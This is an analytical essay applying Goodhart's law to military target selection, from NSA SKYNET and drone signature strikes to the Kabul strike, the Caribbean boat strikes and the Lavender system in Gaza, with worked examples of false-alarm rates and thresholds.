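The highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide about him lists him as both a member of al-Qaeda and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan denies any association with al-Qaeda. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job required him to travel where militants were active and speak often with people who knew them.

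He was a rather good find if the NSA wanted anyone in touch with al-Qaeda's leaders, but a false alarm if it wanted couriers, and he was even further from being a lawful target. He scored high because his occupation gave him travel records that looked like a courier's.

### Leads and targets

None of these calculations estimates how many people were killed. A SKYNET flag was an intelligence lead, and no one has publicly shown that a strike followed from one. An agency also has good reason to keep a courier alive, since he may lead it to the person whose messages he carries, as a courier led the United States to bin Laden. The analysts called their results preliminary, and Popular Science cautions that the agency may have since refined or abandoned the method. Zaidan sued the US government, claiming that SKYNET had put him on a list of people to be killed. A federal judge dismissed his claim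 because the link between SKYNET and any such list was speculation.

This is a fair defence of the program. A list that is 1 percent correct can be excellent as a source of leads, because 4,400 phones are much easier to investigate than 55 million, but it would be indefensible as a list of people to kill. Whether the program is defensible therefore depends on how much checking takes place between the flag and the strike, and on what kind of information that checking uses.

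Surveillance data sometimes did more than produce leads. The Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, relayed a February 2014 report that the NSA's electronic surveillance, rather than human intelligence, was the primary method of locating targets for drone strikes. Locating a target is separate from choosing one, but they become the same task if a force identifies a man by his phone.

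### The strike in Takhar

On 2 September 2010, American special forces bombed a convoy in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan. They were trying to kill Muhammad Amin, whom the NATO-led force, ISAF, described as the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of the province and a member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, concluded that they had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. He was in Takhar to campaign for his nephew in a parliamentary election.

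Unlike the SKYNET analysts, the analysts in this case followed calls from a known suspect. According to emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), a blog post that quotes Clark's report, Amin had been calling a number in Kabul, and the analysts came to believe that its SIM card had passed to him. They thought he had begun using the phone under the alias Zabet Amanullah. Amanullah was in fact a different person, and he and Amin had spoken by phone two days before the attack.

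Clark interviewed survivors, witnesses, police and senior Afghan officials, and senior officers of the unit that carried out the strike. Amin turned out to be alive, and Michael Semple, an expert on the Taliban, interviewed him in Pakistan. One special forces officer told Clark that the unit was not tracking names but "targeting the telephones". *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011) reproduces this remark from the Network's answer to ISAF.

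NATO insisted that it had hit the right man. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel John Dorrian, said in a radio report carried by WEKU (2011) that Amin was "also known as Zabet Amanullah", that multiple sources of intelligence confirmed this, and that the force had tracked him for nearly six months. Clark replied that the force had tracked the wrong man for six months. According to the Long War Journal's *‘Taliban military commissioner’ captured in Afghan north* (2010), ISAF counted 8 to 12 of Amin's bodyguards among the other dead, while provincial officials said the strike had killed 10 civilians from the candidate's convoy. The candidate, who was wounded, said campaign posters clearly marked the vehicles.

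Clark's account is more convincing, mainly because NATO's is very hard to reconcile with Muhammad Amin being alive. If she is right, the strike is a rather simple regressional failure. The mistake about the SIM card existed before anyone acted on it, and nobody had swapped phones to deceive the Americans, as insurgents sometimes do. A phone in contact with a Taliban commander was a reasonable sign of a Taliban member, but a former commander had old acquaintances of his own, so the sign could not distinguish him from the man the force wanted.

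Six months of tracking did not correct the misidentification because every observation relied on the same mistake about who held the phone. More data averages out errors that vary between measurements, such as a poor fix on a phone's location, but this mistake stayed the same every day. Further tracking therefore added details of Amanullah's life to the picture of Amin.

### Confirming a target with a second sign

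The standard remedy for noise is to add a second sign whose errors are independent of the first one's. If the first sign wrongly flags a man, the second is then no more likely to flag him than any other non-fighter. An invented example shows how much depends on this independence. Suppose there are 100 fighters among 100,000 men, and each of two signs flags 80 percent of the fighters and 2 percent of everyone else. One sign alone flags 80 fighters and about 2,000 other men, so about 4 percent of the men it flags are fighters.

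Now the force strikes only men who show both signs. For simplicity, suppose that 80 percent of the fighters who show the first sign also show the second, which leaves 64 fighters. The rows of the table differ only in how often non-fighters who show the first sign also show the second.

| Chance that the second sign flags a man whom the first wrongly flagged | Fighters flagged by both | Other men flagged by both | Share correct |
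|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 64 | 40 | 62% |
| 10% | 64 | 200 | 24% |
| 30% | 64 | 600 | 10% |
| 70% | 64 | 1,400 | 4% |

If the two signs' errors are independent, the second sign multiplies the odds that a flagged man is a fighter by 40. If it repeats 70 percent of the first sign's mistakes, it multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and the force now misses 16 fighters for almost no gain in accuracy. Even raising the chance of a repeated mistake from 2 to 10 percent cuts the share of flagged men who are fighters from 62 to 24 percent, although each sign looks as good as before when tested alone.

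Two signs from the same phone are likely to fall near the bottom of the table. Suppose one sign is travel between certain towns and the other is calls with known militants. A taxi driver whose passengers include militants will set off both false alarms, because his job involves driving to those towns and taking calls from his customers. The overlap is even worse if the force is wrong about who holds the phone, because the phone's location, contacts and daily routine then all describe the wrong man. An analyst might count them as three pieces of evidence, although the same mistake undermines all of them.

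Even if Dorrian was right about "multiple sources", they would therefore be reassuring only if they could have been wrong independently of one another, and Clark found that the force had acted with virtually no human intelligence. An independent source was probably not hard to find, since Amanullah was campaigning openly and provincial officials could identify his convoy. Someone who had met him might have lied or been confused, but not because of a mistaken inference about a SIM card.

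Dorsey and Moffett, writing for the Lieber Institute, note that the law requires parties to a conflict to make efforts to verify that a target is military. The law does not specify how many signs they need or require the signs' errors to be independent. A force could check a target several times using signs that all come from one phone and still learn very little about the person carrying it.

### Counting misidentified people

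Misidentification is only one reason attacks kill civilians. *Mistakes in War* separates it from four other errors in the American counterterrorism campaign: failing to detect civilians, secondary explosions, civilians entering the area after the weapon's release, and faulty estimates of likely civilian harm. In those four cases, the force may have chosen a lawful target and still killed people it did not intend to, so better targeting criteria would do little to prevent those deaths.

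In *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, Lewis drew lessons for the US Joint Staff from incidents in which civilians were harmed. An analyst with a good enough record of such incidents can work out what share began with a misidentified target. That figure would help a force decide where to put its effort, but it doesn't measure how reliable the force's targeting criteria are, because it leaves out the strikes that harmed no civilians.

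Suppose a force records 40 incidents of civilian harm and misidentification caused half of them. That share is the same whether the force carried out 1,000 strikes and misidentified the target in 2 percent of them, or carried out 100 and misidentified the target in 20 percent.

The count will also be too low whenever a force fails to recognise its mistake. ISAF maintained that it had killed the right man in Takhar, so a count based on its own conclusions would not list the strike as a misidentification. This problem is worst where the signs are least reliable, since a force with no independent way to check a target before a strike may well have none afterwards.

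### Is regressional error a Goodhart effect?

One can accept all of this and still deny that it has anything to do with Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this with Garrabrant's basketball example. Taller men are still better players on average after someone starts choosing by height, so height is no worse a measure than before, whereas Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse. If "regressional Goodhart" only means that people cannot perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure, the post argues, it is obvious and a different phenomenon.

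The post considers widening the definition to cover any failure that results from using an imperfect proxy, but favors reserving the name for failures beyond the error that was there from the start. It allows that a regressional effect might deserve its place if defined by surprise, because people tend not to expect that the highest scorers on a proxy will so seldom be the best on the goal, even when the two are closely correlated.

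Manheim replied that his work since the original taxonomy "either admits your points, or addresses them". He cited his paper with Garrabrant, which more clearly draws the connection to this surprising behaviour of extreme scores, and later posts that might clarify how regressional and extremal effects differ. He did not answer the objection that nothing collapses.

The objection seems right as a matter of definition. SKYNET would have produced just as many false alarms if nobody had used its list, and the mistake about Amanullah's phone did not grow because someone wanted to act on it. Calling these cases Goodhart effects might lead an investigator to look for something that went wrong after the force began to use the sign.

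A sign can seem to collapse, though, when a force moves from investigating suspects to screening a population. Suppose that the NSA had run the 0.18 percent version of its program on 1,000 phones, 100 of which belonged to couriers, and that the error rates had stayed the same. About 97 percent of the flags would have been right. When the same program is run on all 55 million phones, almost all of its flags are wrong. Someone who had come to trust it on the small group would find it unreliable on the large one, although its error rates had not changed.

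The category is also useful in practice because a force can measure regressional error before it acts on a sign. But to do this, the force needs enough people whose roles it already knows, and the NSA had only seven known couriers.

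## Extremal effects of criteria used in new settings

A sign that someone is a fighter can become less reliable when a force uses it in a new place, even if fighters are just as common there. Suppose that in the north of a country 1 percent of men are fighters, and that 80 percent of fighters travel in armed groups but only 2 percent of other men do. About 29 percent of the men who travel in armed groups are then fighters. In the south, fighters are just as common and behave the same way, but 40 percent of other men also travel in armed groups, because they take rifles to markets, funerals and weddings. Only about 2 percent of the men who travel in armed groups there are fighters.

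Engineers call this drift. Unlike a shortage of true targets, drift changes the false-alarm rate itself, here from 2 to 40 percent, and a force that measured the rate only in the north will not know it has changed.

Manheim and Garrabrant's two versions of the extremal effect need different repairs. If the rule left out something that also mattered in the north (model insufficiency), a closer study of the north could have corrected it. If something else produces the sign in the south (a change of regime), the force needs to know the south to find that out. The distinction isn't sharp, since anyone can add "region" to the rule and call the failure an omission, but a force can still use it to decide where to look.

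### Gatherings of armed men in Pakistan

The United States began signature strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas in 2008, and they soon made up most of its drone campaign. Only 8 percent of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were top-tier targets or mid-to-high-level organisers, according to a Reuters report. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller cites the report in an abstract reproduced in Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012).

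In a 2013 article, Heller collected 14 signatures from press reports and officials' remarks. He judged five adequate under the law of armed conflict: planning attacks, transporting weapons, handling explosives, and being in an al-Qaeda compound or training camp. He rejected four, including "consorting" with known militants and being in a group of armed men in trucks in an area that al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch controlled. The other five, such as armed men travelling towards a battle, depended on the circumstances.

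Heller's test depends on what a man is doing, but a drone crew can see only how it looks from above. Handling explosives is a legally adequate signature, but on a video feed it may look only like a man lifting something heavy. The New York Times reported in 2012 that sceptics had objected that men loading fertiliser onto a truck could be bomb-makers or farmers. In remarks summarised by UCLA, Heller added that the US government classifies both the signatures and the evidence behind them. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether a strike was lawful or find out whether anyone tested the signature.

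On 17 March 2011, a drone strike killed about 40 people at a bus depot in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. Elders had called a jirga, an open-air council, there to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, reports that one of the elders had told the local military post about the jirga ten days earlier. A few Taliban also attended, because the elders could hardly settle such a dispute without them.

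An American official told reporters that the dead were heavily armed, that some had clear connections to al-Qaeda, and that all had "acted in a manner consistent with AQ-linked militants". But elders at a jirga would behave in much the same way. They gather in a group, many bring rifles, and in Waziristan in 2011 they met with militants because militants held power there.

The best evidence on how unusual this strike was comes from the Associated Press, which in 2012 published villagers' accounts of ten of the deadliest recent strikes in North Waziristan. The villagers counted at least 194 dead, of whom 138 were militants and 56 were civilians or tribal police. The Datta Khel strike killed 38 of those 56. In the other nine strikes, nearly 90 percent of the dead were militants.

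These figures are limited because the villagers decided who counted as a militant, the strikes were not a random sample, and some may have targeted named people. American figures are of little use for checking them, partly because of how officials reportedly counted military-age men. Still, the contrast suggests that the signs worked reasonably well in most of the strikes and failed badly at a public meeting.

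The Datta Khel strike looks like a case of model insufficiency. American drones had watched the district for years, and jirgas (councils) had been common there all along. A rule that also considered the open site, the daylight and the notice to the army might have distinguished a jirga from a training camp without requiring any knowledge of a new country.

### The wedding convoy at Radda

In 2012 the Obama administration also allowed signature strikes in Yemen, where armed men in trucks are a particularly poor sign of militancy. The Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that Yemeni civilians owned about 53 guns per 100 people, second only to the United States.

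On 12 December 2013, a drone launched four Hellfire missiles at 11 cars and pickup trucks near the town of Radda. Human Rights Watch's *A Wedding That Became a Funeral* (2014) concluded that the vehicles were part of a wedding procession, and that the strike killed at least 12 men and wounded at least 15 other people. The bride was among the wounded, according to a Human Rights Watch statement on the report (2014).

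American officials insisted that the dead were members of al-Qaeda. They told the Associated Press anonymously that the operation had targeted Shawqi al-Badani, an al-Qaeda leader, according to Mother Jones' *New Report Suggests Wedding Procession Drone Strike May Have Violated Laws* (2014). Human Rights Watch conceded that the convoy may have included al-Qaeda members but found evidence that "some, if not all" of the casualties were civilians. PBS's *U.S. drone strike may have killed up to a dozen civilians* (2014) reports that the US government investigated twice and refused to publish the details.

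If the officials were right about al-Badani, they were looking for a named man, so this was not a pure signature strike. The convoy could still have misled them, because armed guests at a rural Yemeni wedding can look like an escort. An analyst who believes that an al-Qaeda leader is in one of the cars will probably take ten more vehicles full of armed men as confirmation.

This would be a change of regime. On a battlefield that civilians have fled, nearly every armed convoy is part of the fighting. In rural Yemen, an armed convoy may also be a wedding party, and no amount of battlefield data would reveal that. Rifles are so ordinary there that Yemeni officials gave the families more than 100 Kalashnikovs, along with money, as a customary apology.

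### Eight hours in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber from the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. American forces expected another attack, and some of their intelligence mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city. On 29 August they followed a white Corolla for about eight hours.

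The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid organisation. The New York Times reconstructed his day from security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues.

| What the Americans observed | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| The car stopped near a suspected Islamic State safe house, and someone handed over a bag | Contact with the group | Ahmadi was collecting his employer's laptop |
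| The car made several stops around the city | A bomber's errands | Ahmadi was giving colleagues lifts and running errands for the charity |
| Men carefully loaded heavy containers into the car | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home from the office |
| The car entered a courtyard near the airport | A last stop before an attack | Ahmadi had arrived home |
| A second blast seemed to follow the missile | Proof of a bomb | If there was one, it probably came from a fuel or gas tank |

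The missile killed Ahmadi and nine other civilians, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, at first called the attack a "righteous strike". On 17 September Central Command admitted it was a mistake.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, reviewed the strike and reported his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war and called the strike an honest mistake. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the launch, but he said this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended, among other things, that someone on the strike team challenge its assumptions.

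Confirmation bias explains much of this. None of the observations in the table is strong evidence on its own. But once the team believed the car had come from a safe house, each later stop seemed to support that belief, although the same stop would have looked innocent in any other white Corolla.

The Kabul strike was only partly an extremal failure. Americans had been watching the city for 20 years, and a man loading containers was always a weak sign of a bomb, so much of the error was regressional. The force's template for a car bomber was also insufficient, because it described how bombers load a car but didn't account for how many other people load one the same way. There was also a small change of regime, in the Goodhart sense. The Afghan government had fallen two weeks earlier, water deliveries to Ahmadi's neighbourhood had stopped, and he had begun to bring water home in containers.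 The collapse had also left the Americans with fewer people on the ground who could check.

### Water jugs in Lebanon

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* compares the Kabul strike with one in southern Lebanon in November 2023. A family fleeing the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah stopped to load supplies, including jugs of water, into one of their cars. After they drove on, an Israeli missile hit that car and killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters.

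The article suggests that software may have nominated both cars as targets. Systems like Maven could search drone footage for activity that resembled past car-bomb attacks. A model trained on those attacks might still search for them in wars where car bombs are rare, and flag anyone who loads heavy containers.

This is conjecture, because the article states that it is impossible to know how the targets were selected and offers no evidence that an algorithm was involved in either strike. Said found that people misread what they saw, which is enough to explain the Kabul strike. The suggested mechanism is plausible, and it would be a clear change of regime, because the link between loading a car and bombing someone would have weakened between one war and the next. But two strikes on people who were carrying water are weak evidence that a machine chose them.

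### When a recogniser sees something new

There is firmer evidence that image-recognition software fails in unfamiliar conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In snow, Maven's rate could fall below 30 percent.

In 2021 remarks reported by Defense One, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test that shows how this can happen. Developers trained an experimental program on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then gave it data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. The program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time but was 90 percent confident in its answers. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

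The false confidence makes the error harder to guard against, even if the software acts only on answers above a set level of confidence and sends the rest to a person. The program learns how confident to be from the same data it uses to learn to recognise missiles. If neither ability carries over to the new angle, its mistakes will pass the threshold along with its correct answers.

Both examples are mainly cases of model insufficiency. A missile is the same object from above as from the side, and a tank is the same object in snow, so training on pictures from more angles and in worse weather should help. More pictures would not have helped at Radda, because a recogniser that found every rifle and truck in the procession without error would only have made the convoy look more like a military one.

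These numbers are old, and the software has improved quickly. The Air Force program was experimental, and Simpson's account was anecdotal. The Pentagon does not seem to have published newer recognition rates for Maven by weather or terrain, so there is no good public measure of how much of the weakness remains.

### From militants to smugglers

On 2 September 2025 the United States began destroying boats that it accused of carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) counts at least 249 dead and 81 destroyed vessels by 1 December 2026. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* gives a toll of at least 246 after a strike on 30 November.

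Officials described the campaign to Congress in language from the drone wars. Cohen, Bertrand and colleagues report in *‘Enemy KIA’* that briefers spoke of a "target signature" and of enemies killed in action, while acknowledging that they did not know the names of the dead. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, told them that under such a signature, a boat with certain characteristics would be presumed to be running drugs. He added that the administration might have more direct information that it was not releasing. A former intelligence official saw little difference between this campaign and the drone wars, describing both as network targeting.

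The criteria are secret, but *Killing Spree*, by Isacson and Walsh, compiles most of what is known about them. Isacson and Walsh work for the Washington Office on Latin America, an advocacy group that wants the strikes to stop, and they often rely on press reports. According to the Washington Post, the order for the campaign requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males on board are members or affiliates of a designated organisation, but does not require the force to identify anyone. General Francis Donovan, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress that targeting depends on what a vessel does and on whether the people aboard are affiliated with one of 24 listed groups.

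It is less clear whether drugs must be on board. The Post reported in December 2025 that their presence was one of the factors in assessing affiliation. But in June 2026 Senator Tim Kaine, who has read the classified documents, said that the force uses three criteria and that evidence of narcotics on the boat is not among them. Senator Rand Paul said that weapons are not required either. A statement from Kaine's office describes a decision to kill people "without any meaningful requirement" that they are trafficking drugs. Kaine opposes the campaign, but Paul, who belongs to a different party, agrees with him on this point.

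"Affiliate" also seems to be a loose term. After a classified briefing, Representative Sara Jacobs said an affiliate could be up to "three hops away" from a member of a listed group. Others at the briefing told The Intercept they had the impression that little more than a conversation with a member might make someone an affiliate.

Official claims about who was killed in the boat strikes conflict. In December 2025 the Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, said that intelligence "absolutely confirms who these people are". But The Intercept's *Pentagon Claims It “Absolutely” Knows Who It Killed in Boat Strikes* (2025) cites seven government officials who said the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing. Wilson did not respond when a member of Congress challenged her to present the evidence. Both claims could be true only if "who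 these people are" means the type of person rather than the individual, as in a signature strike.

In an insurgency, a man who is in regular contact with an armed group may well have a lasting role in it, but contact with a drug trafficker might indicate a few days' work rather than membership, because smuggling crews often work by the trip. A local official in La Guajira, Colombia, told the journalism centre El CLIP that the people who move drugs there are independent labourers whom the owners hire for each shipment. The Associated Press investigated nine men killed in strikes after leaving the Venezuelan state of Sucre and found that most were on their first or second run. The nine included a fisherman and a motorcycle-taxi driver, and also a well-known local crime boss.

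The boats are also ambiguous, because fishermen and smugglers use the same kind of speedboat on the same coasts. People familiar with the traffic told El CLIP that boats that take drugs out commonly bring passengers home. The same boat could then travel the same route in both directions with different people on board.

The first strike may have hit such a boat. It killed 11 people, while almost all of the others killed between one and four, according to The Intercept's *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (2026). Smuggling boats that American authorities stopped in earlier years usually carried three or four people. Eleven was far outside that range, which should have made analysts doubt that the usual explanation applied. Officials classified one of the dead as a member of a listed group and the other ten as affiliates. When asked at a classified briefing whether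 any of them could have been victims of human trafficking, Rear Admiral Brian Bennett answered, "They could be."

A missile usually destroys the evidence of whether a boat carried contraband, so the closest thing to a measured error rate comes from the Coast Guard, which stops and searches suspected boats. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, about one in five of the vessels it stopped on suspicion had no contraband aboard. The figure is an uncertain guide to the strikes because some crews may have thrown their cargo overboard, and the military may choose boats to destroy more or less carefully than boats to board. The Pentagon won't disclose how it decides which boats to destroy and which to board.

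The administration argues that it is in an armed conflict with the listed groups. According to a secret Justice Department memo described by Isacson and Walsh, the groups use drug money to pay for attacks on allied governments. A later, published opinion claims that the United States may kill people who assist in "war-sustaining activities". Heller had rejected that idea for signature strikes, arguing that they could not be based on activities such as financing or housing fighters. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told the Senate in June 2026 that a legal officer rules on every strike, PBS reported. A White House spokeswoman told CNN that all the strikes had been against "designated narcoterrorists".

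Most outside lawyers who have written about the campaign reject its premise. A Just Security analysis concludes that the law of armed conflict does not apply, and that neither that law nor human rights law would allow the United States to target the boats, drugs or crews. Ecuadorian fishermen who survived one strike and the families of two Trinidadians killed in another have sued. The Pentagon's inspector general is examining whether the military followed its targeting procedures, but not whether the strikes are legal, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Pacific Ocean, killing 5 people*.

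The legal dispute affects whether this is a Goodhart effect. If the critics are right, a smuggler is a criminal suspect and not a lawful target, so better signs of smuggling would not make the strikes lawful, and the error would be in the goal rather than the proxy. The critics have the stronger case, since the government has published no evidence that these groups are fighting a war against the United States. On the administration's own theory, the proxy can still fail, mainly through a change of regime, because contact with a group and travel on a known route mean something different among hired boatmen than among insurgents. Leaving cargo and weapons out of the criteria would be a plainer failure, a case of model insufficiency.

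### Testing a sign again in each new setting

The obvious remedy is to test a criterion again before using it somewhere new. For software, Just Security's article on protected emblems proposes requiring commanders to certify, before deployment, that a targeting system has been validated for the local civilian conditions and aid workers.

A force can measure how often a criterion wrongly flags civilians in a new setting even if it knows of few fighters there, because the test requires only known civilians. Before treating armed convoys as suspicious in a Yemeni province, analysts could watch the roads for a month and ask local people what each convoy was. If none of 3,000 known civilians showed a sign, and they were a representative sample, the force could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 civilians did. A force that can't identify civilians can still track how often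 the sign appears. If it appears ten times as often in a new province as in the old one, the likelier explanation is that more civilians there show it, not that there are many more fighters.

Developers can test a recogniser on images from the local terrain, season and sensor, and check whether answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. More images from the old setting will not supply a missing viewing angle or correct a mistaken belief about what a convoy means. Correcting that belief also requires someone who knows the place and can tell the force, without being asked, that a convoy may be a wedding party.

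Tests also go out of date. A test completed in Kabul in July 2021 would have missed the later change in how Ahmadi's neighbourhood got its water, and a commander who expects a bomb within hours has no time to run another. He could still place less trust in signs that nobody has checked since conditions changed.

The boat campaign has time to test its criteria, and the means already exist. The Coast Guard still boards boats in the same waters, so analysts could check before each search whether the vessel met the secret criteria for a missile strike. After a few hundred searches, they would know how often the criteria pick out boats that carry drugs. They could also ask the crew members who they were.

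## Lowering the threshold to produce more targets

An armed force that wants more targets lowers the threshold, which adds people whose scores were previously too low to act on. Most of the mathematical work on Goodhart's law instead describes a regulator who raises the threshold until only extreme scorers remain.

In an invented example, a program scores 530,000 men, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 2 for members and 0 for the other men. For simplicity, every member is a lawful target.

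| Threshold | Members flagged | Others flagged | Total flagged | Share correct | Share correct among the men just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,800 | 700 | 5,400 | 88% | – |
| 2.5 | 9,300 | 3,100 | 12,400 | 75% | 65% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 11,400 | 26,400 | 57% | 41% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 roughly triples the number of members the program finds, but the number of other men it flags rises 17-fold.

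The share correct at each threshold also overstates accuracy among the newest cases, because it averages them with the stronger cases flagged earlier. At a threshold of 2, 57 percent of all flagged men are members, but only 41 percent of the 14,000 men added in the last step are. For a man with a score of s, the odds of membership are 0.06 × e^(2s − 2), where 0.06 is the ratio of members to other men. A man who scores exactly 2 therefore has about a 31 percent chance of being a member. The law's presumption of protection applies to him as an individual, and the average for the whole list is a poor measure of his own chance of membership.

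For the same reason, an error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another. Suppose the force investigates a random sample of the men who score above 3 and correctly concludes that 12 percent of them are not members. If it then lowers the threshold to 2 and still assumes 12 percent, it will expect a little over 3,000 mistakes on its list, but there will be about 11,400, even though the program has not changed.

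Whether lowering the threshold raises or lowers the share of correct targets depends on the kind of error. With the heavy-tailed errors in the earlier lookout example, lowering it from 2 to 1 raised the share correct from 4 to 17 percent, because most of the highest scores were flukes. A force can find out whether its own list will become more or less accurate only by checking some of the people it is about to add.

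### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed public account of a force that moved its threshold comes from two investigations of Israel's war in Gaza by +972 Magazine and Local Call, Israeli sister publications. The first, *‘A Mass Assassination Factory’* (Abraham, 2023), described Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), a system that nominates buildings as targets. Radar Africa's summary of that investigation, *Israel using AI to id civilian targets, maximizing Palestinian deaths*, relays a claim that Gospel had generated 100 new targets a day since 2021. The previous record in Gaza was 50 a year, so the rate had risen about 730-fold.

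Software can find real targets that analysts never had time to look for, so a rise this steep doesn't prove that standards fell. But intelligence sources compared the work to a factory where people are judged by how many targets they produce. As a performance measure, targets per day counts only output, as does Central Command's claim of 1,000 an hour in the Iran war.

The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), concerned a system that nominates people as targets. It draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had direct experience of using AI to generate targets. In earlier wars, they said, the army marked only senior operatives for attack in their homes. An officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was at home. After Hamas led the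 attack of 7 October 2023, the army decided to mark every member of the military wing for attack at home, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of them, too many for officers to investigate one by one, and the army had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

Lavender's developers trained it on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for characteristics these operatives shared. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.

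A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples of features that could raise a person's score include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used features like these, they would have become less informative during the war, because civilians under bombardment also move house and lose or share their phones. The people Lavender mistakenly flagged included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned.

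### The sample behind the 10 percent error rate

For about the first two weeks of the war, analysts used Lavender only as an aid. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. +972 Magazine reports that after this check, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Four of the magazine's sources said Lavender marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants.

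If the sample and the list of 37,000 people were based on the same threshold, a 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. A senior officer whom the article calls B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total "changed all the time", depending on where the army set the threshold. If the army checked the sample at a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, the error rate on the longer list was probably above 10 percent.

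Sample size is a much smaller problem. A sample of 300 people, for example, would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 86 to 93 percent for the share correct.

The checkers' definition of a correct identification matters more. Affiliation with Hamas, which also governed Gaza, is a much broader category than membership of its military wing. It can cover recruiters and financiers, whom the ICRC's guidance generally treats as civilians. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If the checkers defined affiliation as loosely, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification.

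B.'s description of the bar therefore seems to cover two changes that would both produce more targets. The army could lower the score at which it attacked, or it could broaden its definition of an operative. If it lowered the score, a later check should show that a smaller share of targets were correct. A broader definition might not affect that share at all, because the checkers would now count the extra people as operatives. B. said that when the definition was broader, the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He called it a shame to waste bombs on them because they didn't really endanger soldiers.

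### Twenty seconds for each target

B. said he spent about 20 seconds making sure that a junior suspect was a man before approving a strike, usually by listening to a voice. The army assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake, since the military wings have no women. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

This check uses a second sign. It can catch a phone that a militant has given to his wife, but not one he has given to his son or brother, which B. described as a common error. It also can't tell a male police officer from a male fighter. As the threshold falls, the added names include more and more civilian men, whom the check does not protect.

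Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The air force usually struck at night, using unguided bombs against junior suspects. The sources said a man is easier to find at home than during military activity. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official responsible for civilian protection, says of American strikes in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* that a target is easier to locate at night but also more likely to be surrounded by his family.

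Home strikes make each mistake on the target list much deadlier. When the army attacked a real operative at home, it reportedly accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths. If Lavender had flagged the wrong man, there was no lawful target in the house to weigh against those deaths. Sometimes the army struck a house when the man was not there, because nobody had checked in real time.

Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that in war, verifying a junior militant isn't worth an officer's time, and that the army had to accept the margin of error. Both arguments have some merit, because grieving people make mistakes too and analysts' time is limited. But they depend on knowing the margin of error, and a force that changes its threshold from day to day doesn't know it unless it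 repeats the check.

B. also said the threshold moved because his superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". On days when too few people scored high enough, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military disputes most of this account. It denied to +972 that the list existed. It said that its tools only help officers and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is legitimate. International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes a statement in which the military said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". The military also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, but it had acknowledged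 in November 2023 that it used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to the same article.

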